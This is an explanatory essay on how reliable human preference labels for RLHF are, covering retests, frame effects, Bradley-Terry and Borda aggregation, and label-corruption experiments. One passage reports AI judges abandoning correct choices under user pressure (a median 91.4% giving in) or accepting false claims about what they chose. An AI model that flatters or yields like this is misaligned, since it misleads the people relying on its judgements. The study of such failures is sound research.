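A single label can't show whether the annotator would give it again. A 65–35 split between the direct and the thorough response about leaving a job could come from annotators with firm preferences or from annotators with no preference at all. The most direct way to find out is to ask some of them again.

### Four ways to ask again

The cheapest check is to show an annotator the same pair again later. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeats should make up 5% to 8% of each annotator's work, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that the annotator can't simply recall the first answer. In their example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at 50 cents a label, so repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels and $250 to a $5,000 budget.

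If a rater changes her answer when asked the same question about the same pair, her answer depended on something besides the pair and the question, perhaps a slip, her mood, or whichever consideration came to mind first. An unchanged answer can show that her preference lasted, but not that she had it before she was first asked, because she may have formed it then. She may also just remember what she clicked.

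Repeating a comparison with the two responses in reverse order costs no more than repeating it unchanged, and it exposes annotators who favour one side of the screen. Reversing only half of the repeats lets the company separate the effect of the new order from the effect of time passing, which it couldn't do if it reversed them all.

Rewording the question takes more work, because someone has to write versions that ask for the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a matched pair. They reject "accurate" and "accurate and complete", since the second version adds a criterion. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even though the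 annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task. The paper's own study of 10 freelance annotators gave a result consistent with this. These figures measure agreement between different people, so they could fall because annotators interpreted the new guidelines differently from one another. Giving both versions to the same person tests more directly whether a label survives rewording.

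The company can also ask about related items. For example, it could ask an annotator who prefers the direct response about quitting a job to compare a direct and a thorough response about moving abroad. This check is the hardest to interpret because, if she switches to the thorough response, she may have no settled view of directness, or she may want blunt advice about jobs and detailed advice about moving abroad.

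None of these checks will catch an annotator who always reads "helpful" as emotionally supportive, or one who always picks the longer response to avoid reading. To find these annotators, the company has to interview annotators about how they understood the question, or look for items on which two groups of annotators disagree despite agreeing on most others. Psychologists call the second method differential item functioning.

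### Answering without an opinion

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he published an analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had changed their answers to policy questions from one interview to the next. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Answers to it four years apart differed about as much as answers two years apart, whereas they should have differed more if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that some people held a stable opinion on this question and the rest answered as if at random.

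Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could produce unstable answers even among people who hold opinions. A company should therefore discard unstable labels if the raters had no opinion, but rewrite the question if it was vague.

A rate of changed answers can't settle this by itself. Suppose 20% of annotators change their answer when they see a pair again. On Converse's account, some of them have firm preferences and the rest toss coins. Half of the coin-tossers will change their answer by chance, so a flip rate of 20% means that 40% of annotators have no preference. But perhaps everyone leans one way, choosing her favoured response with probability s each time. The chance that two of her answers differ is then

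$$2s(1-s)$$

which equals 20% when s is about 0.89. In the first case 40% of the labels are worthless, and in the second every label is a little noisy.

Asking a third time doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that 30% of annotators will not give the same answer all three times. Asking a fourth time does. An annotator who answers at random has a 3/8 chance of splitting her four answers evenly, so Converse's account predicts that 15% of all annotators will do so. If every annotator instead gives her favored answer with the same probability s, the figure is 6s²(1 − s)², or 6%.

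### Unstable ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in two existing datasets. In PRISM, published in 2024, people talked to AI models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain ratings, so the results may not apply to comparisons.

PRISM looked for pairs of very similar prompts from the same person and called the person's ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. It used 15 because that is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within people's ratings. By that standard, 136 of 683 pairs (about 20%) were inconsistent, and about 27% of the annotators had at least one inconsistent pair.

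Only 65 of the 136 pairs contained the same response as well as the same prompt. In the other 71, the person may have given different scores because one response was better, so we can't conclude that people contradicted themselves 20% of the time. The rate is about 55% in an appendix that uses a much larger pool of pairs, but that pool may include many good responses paired with bad ones, because PRISM participants scored several models' responses to the same prompt.

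In 44 of the 65 pairs, the same model had also written both responses. The researchers sorted these 44 cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
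| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

This sorting rests on the researchers' judgement. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the exchange. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other people might sort borderline cases differently. Some of the swings might also reflect context. A participant could give a greeting 100 when another model has replied with nonsense, and 50 when every model has greeted her equally well. Because the researchers sorted only the cases in which the score had changed, their 57% for non-attitudes is a share of inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings.

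Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so there the researchers tested sensitivity to wording. They found seven pairs of similar requests and judged that three of them were equivalent in substance. For those three, 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings were more than 30 points apart, and 70.8% were within 15 points. The three pairs gave very different results:

| Requests | Average ratings of the two versions | More than 30 points apart |
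| --- | --- | --- |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. But the two versions aren't obviously equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone reading quickly could take the second for an engineering question.

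A bigger problem is that no one rated identical wording twice, so we can't tell how many ratings would have moved by 30 points even with the same wording. Seven pairs are also very few, and one researcher decided which were equivalent. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that its annotators were all in the United States and that they rated requests in English, not a model's responses to them.

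Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators change which requests are judged harmful. To measure consistency, they grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy, and divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance of randomly chosen sets of that person's ratings. A low ratio indicates consistency. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and report that removing the less consistent people flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

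The 18.6% figure is probably too high. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels contained only the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 changed when they contained only the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts together. If so, removing the less consistent annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or about 11%.

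The ratio also doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. An annotator who considers one privacy request harmless and another dangerous will get a high ratio, so a company that filters on it might lose some of its most discerning annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model, which they call an open question. They found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, which suggests that a company can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

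### Carelessness or a close call

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain these ratings, because PluriHarms excluded anyone who failed its attention checks and the remaining annotators rated clear-cut requests sensibly. Inattentive annotators, they argue, should have rated those requests erratically too.

This makes general carelessness unlikely, but attention can lapse on a single item. A tired annotator can quickly see that a question about a banker's degree is harmless and still misread a technical question about boron levels. A better test would record response times and ask each person the same question many times.

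*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and people completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs recurred in every session, three with an obvious answer and three without. The researchers changed the left-to-right order of the patients and the order of the facts about them to make repeats harder to recognise. In the larger of their two studies, they showed each of the six pairs twice per session, recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who completed at least half of the questions.

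For each person and pair, the researchers calculated stability, the share of the person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Stability averaged at least 99% for the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% for the three hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people chose the same patient every time in all six pairs. In the smaller study, which had 19 people and simpler cases, stability was 90% to 95% on the pairs meant to be hard.

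Stability is the share of a person's answers that favor the patient they chose more often, so a person tossing a coin would score about 59% over 20 answers. At 86% stability, the chance that two of a person's answers to the same hard pair differ is roughly one in five, not 14%. This estimate is based on the averages and the spread between people.

Repeating a question can show a company whether a near-even split comes from disagreement between people or from a lack of preference. In one of the hard pairs, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited longer. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work more hours. Patient A received 53% of all the answers, but individual stability was 86%, far above the 59% for coin-tossers. Most of the split therefore came from disagreement between people who usually repeated their own choices.

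People took longer when they chose the patient they usually rejected, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6, which is evidence against carelessness. The researchers had also discarded every session in which someone failed an attention check, and they asked people in the larger study to confirm each choice. People went back to change a choice on fewer than 2% of the repeated pairs.

Difficulty fits the results better. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients in a pair were for that person. On the hard pairs, answers tended to be less stable when the gap was smaller (a correlation of 0.43). This correlation may be slightly too high, because the repeated pairs supplied about a fifth of the answers used to estimate the weights. It also doesn't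 show whether people found the patients equally deserving or couldn't compare them.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of different people. A model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise, so two models of the same person can disagree even if that person followed the same rules in both sessions. For a simulated decision-maker who always followed the same rules, models of different sessions agreed only 89% of the time. The 80% and the 73% are also not directly comparable, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, which should have made them more precise.

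Retests of comparison labels on AI responses are rare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of what people want from chatbots that remember things about them, 10 people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The scale included "about the same", so some of the other cases may have been changes to a tie rather than reversals. Agreement was 74% when people had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few labels, that gap could easily be chance, but the researchers still decided to test their models only on the "much better" labels.

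That decision makes sense for removing labels that would change by themselves, but the 1971 gambling experiments suggest it may not remove labels that depend on the response format.

Some judgements of AI responses are very stable. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. That is a lenient standard, which random ratings would meet about half the time, but they would not have met it every time here. People may find it easier to judge how alike two texts are than which is better, because judging similarity involves weighing fewer competing qualities.

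### Defending a choice one didn't make

Research on choice blindness suggests that showing an annotator her choice and asking her to explain it may be an unreliable way to check a label. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained, often in detail, why they had preferred the face they had just rejected.

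In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people each compare 20 pairs of short AI responses and choose the better one in each pair. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed them a single response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. On four of those pages, the response was the one they had rejected.

People reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One participant chose a response that mentioned the planet Venus when explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response instead, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

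This is good evidence that people have poor access to the reasons for their choices. If an annotator can fluently justify a response she rejected, her equally fluent justification of one she chose may not describe why she chose it. Her agreement that she made a choice doesn't confirm the label either.

But an unnoticed swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. To notice the swap, the annotator has to remember the text she picked and be willing to believe that the page is wrong, and she needed to do neither to make her choice. She might pick the direct response every time because she values directness, and still accept the other one when the page presents it as her choice, because both responses answer the same question and she has no reason to suspect a trick.

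The written justifications support this distinction. AI raters who didn't know whether anyone had reported a swap compared each justification with both responses. In 69 of the 200 cases, the person had not reported the swap, but her justification matched the response she had originally chosen. In 42 it matched the response on the page, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. So people's justifications often still reflected their original choice even when they raised no objection. Some people may also have noticed a swap without reporting it, since nine participants described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards but had reported none of their own swaps.

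Wu argues that the experiment reveals a weakness in the labels used for RLHF. But the participants made their choices before the swap, so the experiment didn't test whether they would choose the same way again. Testing that would require showing them the same pairs again without deception, which Wu lists as future work. The experiment also differs from most annotation jobs, in which people don't write justifications and can often still see both responses.

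Wu then gave 15 AI judges a similar test. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. The next message calmly stated that the model had chosen the other response and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

The comparison with people is only approximate, because each model still had its first answer in the conversation, while people had to rely on memory. When Wu removed the reasons from the first answer and left only the choice, four models accepted the false attribution significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected it almost every time. Some models may have been comparing the new message with their earlier reasons, while others could use the responses themselves.

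Social pressure had a much larger effect. Another version of the message correctly stated the model's choice, then called the other response much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This failure differs from choice blindness because a model can correctly identify its choice and still abandon it to agree with the user. Several of the models were small, and newer ones have replaced many of them, so the exact rates may not hold for current judges. Still, a company that audits an AI judge should repeat the original question in a fresh conversation, because asking "Are you sure?" may mostly measure how readily the model gives in.

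### An audit of repeated labels

Suppose a company expects its annotators to change about 20% of their labels when they see a pair again, roughly the rate for the hard kidney pairs. It wants to estimate the true rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the repeats are independent, it needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

repeated pairs. They won't be fully independent, because some annotators are steadier than others. If each annotator repeats m pairs, the company should multiply n by

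$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between changes made by the same person. With 20 repeats each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the company needs about 480 repeats from 24 annotators. With five repeats each, the multiplier is only 1.2 and about 295 repeats are enough, but they must come from 59 annotators. Spreading the repeats across more people gives a better estimate for the same money.

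However, it measures each person's consistency less precisely. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator for this purpose, and even that gives a rough estimate. If an annotator changes 4 answers out of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Twenty repeats are enough to find people who are answering at random. If the company reviews everyone who changes eight or more answers, it will catch about 87% of those who choose by coin toss and wrongly flag about 3% of those whose true rate is 20%.

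The company also needs to know which way the answers move. Suppose every pair in the audit contains a direct response and a thorough one, and the company has recorded which is which beforehand. For 246 pairs, annotators answer "Which response is more useful?" both times. For another 246, they answer that question once and "Which response is less likely to mislead?" once, in random order. These invented results show what might happen:

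| | Same question twice | Question reworded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed answers | 30 of 246 (12%) | 49 of 246 (20%) |
| From the direct response to the thorough one | 16 | 35 |
| From the thorough response to the direct one | 14 | 14 |

In the second column, the direction runs from the "useful" question to the "mislead" question, whichever came first.

If changes are random, each is equally likely to go either way. Of 30 changes, about 15 should favour the thorough response, and 16 did. Of the 49 changes under the new wording, 24 or 25 should, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The actual number was 35, three standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This is McNemar's test. If many of the changes came from the same few people, the company should allow for that here too. The new wording moved a net 21 of the 246 labels, or 8.5 percentage points,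 towards the thorough response.

Rewording could push some people towards directness and others towards thoroughness, so equal numbers of changes in each direction wouldn't prove that it had no effect. The company therefore also needs the pairs with an unchanged question. If answers change more often when the question is reworded than when it stays the same, the wording has affected them, even if the changes cancel out. The PluriHarms requests about finding weaknesses in an app could be an example. Average harm ratings for the two versions differed by about one point, although 22% of annotators moved by more than 30. The two versions of the reactor request differed by 15 points on average, so those changes were at least partly in one direction.

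Collecting more labels will average out random changes but not directional ones, so the company has to decide which question it meant to ask. If both are fair ways of asking, it should record that for some pairs the answer depends on which one it uses.

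## Fitting a reward model to labels that depend on the frame

A frame is any feature of how a question is asked that isn't supposed to affect the answer, such as wording or order. A company that doesn't record the frame behind each label can still fit a reward model that gives every response a single score. But the gap between two responses' scores, and even which response scores higher, may then depend on how many labels came from each frame.

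### The mix of frames sets the score

Suppose annotators always pick the direct response A when the question is "Which response is more useful?" and always pick the thorough response B when it is "Which response is less likely to mislead?" If 70% of the labels come from the "useful" wording, then 70% favour A, and the Bradley-Terry formula fits that share with a gap of

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

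If only 30% of the labels come from the "useful" wording, the gap is −0.85 and B leads. The company has changed only how often it asks each question, and no annotator has changed her mind.

More data from the same mix doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the gap more precise, and the company set that gap when it scheduled the questions. The standard error of the gap after n labels is 1/√(n × 0.7 × 0.3). With 100 labels, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.3, and with 10,000 it runs from 0.80 to 0.89.

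Random error behaves differently. Let p be the share of labels that would favour A without mistakes, and let e be the chance that a mistake swaps any given label. The share that actually favours A is then

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as e is below one half, the share of labels favoring A stays on the same side of 50% as p, so errors shrink the reward gap but don't reverse it. If everyone prefers A, the gap is 2.20 with 10% errors, 0.85 with 30% and 0.20 with 45%. The gap at 30% is exactly the same as the one from the mixture of wordings.

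### How fitting turns frames into voters

A mix of frames can have stranger effects when there are three or more responses to compare. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples include the annotator's identity, her passing irrationality and the criterion she was applying. An unrecorded frame also fits the definition. They proved that standard fitting combines preferences from different hidden contexts using a voting rule called the Borda count.

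The proof is short. Suppose every pair of responses appears equally often and the model is free to give each response any score. Write p(a, c) for the share of labels, over all frames, in which response a beats response c. At the best fit, no small change to a's score can reduce the total penalty, and setting that slope to zero gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

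The left side is the number of wins the formula predicts for a if it meets every other response once. The right side is the number it actually gets on average. If we add ½ to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of the score for every response. The scores must therefore rank responses by total wins, which is the Borda count.

We can see how this affects frames by adding a response E, which is a copy of B with a useful sentence removed. E scores 5 for directness and 6.5 for thoroughness.

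| Wording | Weight on directness | A | B | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "More useful" | 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| "Less likely to mislead" | 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

Suppose 60% of the labels come from the "useful" wording. A beats B in 60% of their comparisons and E in 60%, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B beats A in 40% and E every time, so its win rates add up to 1.4. The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for E, so the reward model scores B above A even though A wins most of the comparisons between them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as an old and well-known flaw of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head.

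Without E in the data, A would have led B by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The reversal comes from the fitting, since every annotator answers every pair as before. In the decoy effect, by contrast, people change their minds about A and B when a third option appears. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that reweighting the labels can stop near-copies from influencing the fit in this way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified a case in which hidden context is harmless. If it shifts the value of each response by an independent random amount, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution, the fitted scores keep the order of the average values. Ordinary noise may nearly meet this condition, but a change of wording doesn't, because it shifts the value of A one way and the values of B and E together the other way.

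Comparisons also omit how much is at stake in each context. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the poorer minority needs the information badly. Suppose a mention of the grant loses 80% of users one point of value each and gains the other 20% twenty points each. The average gain is 3.2 points, but 80% of the labels go against mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options correctly by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

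The Borda result assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, which is far from true of real datasets. Most requests have only a few responses, and the model has to generalise from them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an objection by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce endlessly many responses and changes as data comes in. The Borda count is best used as a guide to which responses fitting tends to favour, and fitting to a real dataset can give worse results. Suppose annotators compare B with A only under the "useful" wording and E with A only under the "mislead" wording, and never compare B with E. If B always loses to A and E always beats A, the model ranks E above B, although B is better under both wordings. A company can prevent this by assigning wordings to pairs at random.

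### When every frame agrees and the score doesn't

If the company mixes the frames evenly across pairs, and the model can give each response any score, the model will score B above E. Within each frame, B beats E and everything that E beats, so B wins more comparisons than E. For the same reason, the model will preserve the order of any two responses on which all the rankings agree.

But a real reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so it can't set each response's score separately. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest restricted model, a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that when this model is fitted with the Bradley-Terry penalty, or with any of a broad family of similar penalties, it can score one response below another even though everyone prefers the first.

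Ge and colleagues treated people as the voters. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) instead used principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which is mathematically equivalent. Neither paper treats frames as voters, but the proofs require only a set of rankings and a share of the data for each. It therefore seems to follow that a fitted reward model can also reverse a comparison on which every frame agrees. This is an inference that nobody appears to have tested on real frames.

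The running example shows how this could happen with A, B and a very blunt response F, which scores 10 for directness and 1.5 for thoroughness. The ranking is F, A, B under the "useful" wording and B, A, F under the "mislead" wording. When 70% of labels come from the "useful" wording, the best-fitting reward scores rise in equal steps, from 0 for B to 0.58 for A and 1.15 for F.

A model whose only inputs are directness and thoroughness has to reproduce those steps with two weights. Going from B to A adds 3 points of directness and removes 3 of thoroughness. Going from A to F adds 2 points of directness and removes 2.5 of thoroughness. Both steps are worth 0.58 only if the weights are −0.192 on directness and −0.384 on thoroughness. Because both weights are negative, improving B by one point on each quality lowers its score by 0.58, although annotators would prefer the improved version under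 either wording.

The improved response in this example wasn't in the training data. Ge and colleagues proved the harder case, in which a reward model misranks a pair even though the improved response is in the training data and everyone prefers it. In their construction, the two responses in that pair are almost identical, so misranking them adds little to the penalty, while disputed pairs whose responses differ more determine the weights.

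Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the problem can also occur with more flexible models, in which the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width. Their neural-network proof requires a dataset that grows quickly with the width of the network and has responses in very particular positions. The proofs don't show how common the problem is in ordinary data.

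Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) provide a little evidence on that in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They designed a method that penalises a weighted-sum model for contradicting a unanimous or majority comparison. On a real dataset with labels from identified annotators, it produced 16% fewer contradictions than ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting. So the ordinary model does contradict such comparisons in practice, though the total doesn't separate unanimous cases from contested ones. They also found an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but they say the theorem still holds once the value is corrected.

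Better data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that weighted-sum models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, the differences all have the same length, and some further assumptions hold. No company could meet those conditions exactly, but it can check that its reward model scores the winner higher on pairs where every wording gave the same winner.

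### Why labels can't show which frame is right

Even a perfect record of how annotators answer in every frame leaves open which answers show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave a general proof of this. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function R for what she wants and a "planner" p that turns what she wants into actions, with all her biases included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

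$$\pi = p(R)$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour regardless. Applied to an annotator who picks A under one wording and B under the other, this leaves at least four explanations:

- She prefers A, and the "mislead" wording distorts her answer.
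- She prefers B, and the "useful" wording distorts her answer.
- She has no preference and follows the wording.
- She wants the opposite of whatever she picks, and always picks wrongly.

All four predict the same labels. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory, the usual way to choose between theories that fit equally well, doesn't rule out even the last one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person. Turning a sensible account into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so the two programs are about equally long. Some absurd accounts are even shorter than the sensible one. For example, an account in which a person wants exactly what she does at every moment needs no description of her biases. This part of the argument is less formal than the one-line proof, since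 the length of a program depends on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone inferring preferences needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what should count that can't be drawn from the observations. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Nearly everyone would accept that a response isn't better for being on the left of the screen. It is much harder to find an assumption that everyone accepts for choosing between "more useful" and "less likely to mislead".

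### Swapping labels on purpose

Researchers who corrupt labels on purpose know which ones are wrong, so they don't face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. In the same paper as the choice-blindness study, Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), on deliberately swapped labels. The data were about 160,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

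Wu measured the average margin, which is the score of the response that people chose minus the score of the one they rejected. A fitted curve puts the point at which the margin halves at 16.3% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, fell far more slowly. These are the figures for the smaller model:

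| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The formula for random error explains much of the difference. If annotators would split 90–10 on a pair, swapping 10% of the labels turns that into 82–18. The score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52, but accuracy is unaffected because it depends only on which response wins. A smaller score gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse model, since halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

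Wu did find, though, that swapping 10% of labels changed which response the smaller model scored higher in 11% of test pairs. Accuracy hardly moved because some of these changes corrected errors and others introduced them. With 30% of labels swapped, the ranking changed in 20% of pairs. The correlation between score and response length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29.

To see whether this would affect a chatbot, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 requests and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The undamaged model then scored the selected responses. The benefit over choosing at random shrank as more labels were swapped, and disappeared at 50%, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. More worryingly, the damaged models' own scores kept rising with the number of responses to choose from, so a company watching only those scores would have thought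 selection was working.

The effect also depended on which labels Wu swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the signal in both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, disagreement with the undamaged version was 40% after the small-margin swap and 23% after the large-margin swap. People also change their answers most often on close pairs, as the repeated kidney decisions showed, so label problems may be concentrated where they do the most harm.

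These random swaps are a stand-in for real frame effects, and they probably understate how serious the problem can be. Random swaps can erase a signal but can't reverse it until they pass 50%. A wording or layout pushes labels in a consistent direction, such as towards shorter responses, and the reward model can learn that direction. The 16% and 33% figures are therefore not safe limits for frame effects. They also come from two small models and one dataset, which Wu estimates already had 10% to 15% noise, and Wu didn't run full reinforcement learning. The larger model tolerated about twice as many swaps, and the reward models that companies use are usually larger still.

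Damage on this scale has gone unnoticed before. Wu mentions a bug in the scoring of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by reading the data, months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Modelling the noise, the spread or the frame

The simplest repair is to build the error rate into the formula. If a company believes that mistakes swap 20% of its labels, it can infer from the observed 70% for A that the true share is (0.7 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4), or 83%, which raises the reward gap from 0.85 to 1.61. This is the right correction for slips, but when the labels differ because of the two wordings, it treats part of the minority frame's answers as mistakes and pushes the model further toward whichever frame the company happened to use more. Wu objects more generally that these corrections assume the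 errors follow an identifiable pattern.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that a beats b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal probability from the earlier model of forced choices. A large σ suggests that the response's value depends on something hidden. A single pair can't reveal it, since a 70% share for A fits a mean gap of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a gap of 5.2 with a spread of 10. The model has to learn the spread from how responses fare across many comparisons.

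They tested it on the Anthropic dataset that Wu later used, in which the frame is known to vary. Annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the combined data don't record which. The share of variation in scores explained by the text of the responses was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. A company could treat such a drop as a warning that its labels mix answers to two different questions.

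They then tried the models on jailbreaks, requests written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Another version of the new model, which gives a probability to each of several possible scores, preferred it 32.1% of the time when they used its average score, but only 13.4% when they used a score near the bottom of each response's range. With the low score, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Scoring by the low end makes sense when one of the hidden questions is about harm. It makes less sense for A and B, because each response does badly under one wording and comparing their worst cases doesn't settle which wording to follow.

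Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, object that a range of scores leaves such preferences undecided. They give the context to the reward model as an input, and they divide its error into two parts. Let Δ be the true gap between two responses averaged over contexts, and let Δ_z be the gap in context z, which has probability p(z). With hats for the model's estimates,

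$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta_z - \hat{\Delta}_z| + \sum_z |\hat{\Delta}_z|\,|p(z) - \hat{p}(z)|$$

The first sum is the error in predicting preferences within each context, and the second is the error in guessing which context applies. In the running example, A leads by 0.6 under one wording and trails by 0.6 under the other. If both wordings deserve equal weight, the average gap is zero. A model that predicts both gaps exactly but assumes a 70–30 mix gives an average of 0.24, and all of that error comes from the second sum.

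To test the first part, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 comparisons in which changing the context reverses the preference. For example, one request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and one context asks for nutritional facts and history while the other asks for the effect on the food industry. Without the context, a reward model based on the open model Mistral-7B agreed with the intended answers 51% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the context raised agreement to 86.7%, and further training on such data raised it to 98.5%. They deliberately made these cases easy, so the 98.5% figure probably overstates how well the method handles subtle contexts. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena with added context, the further-trained model reached 90.9%, compared with 77.6% for the original model without context. They also found that 16 to 32 of a person's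 choices were enough to infer a useful profile of that person.

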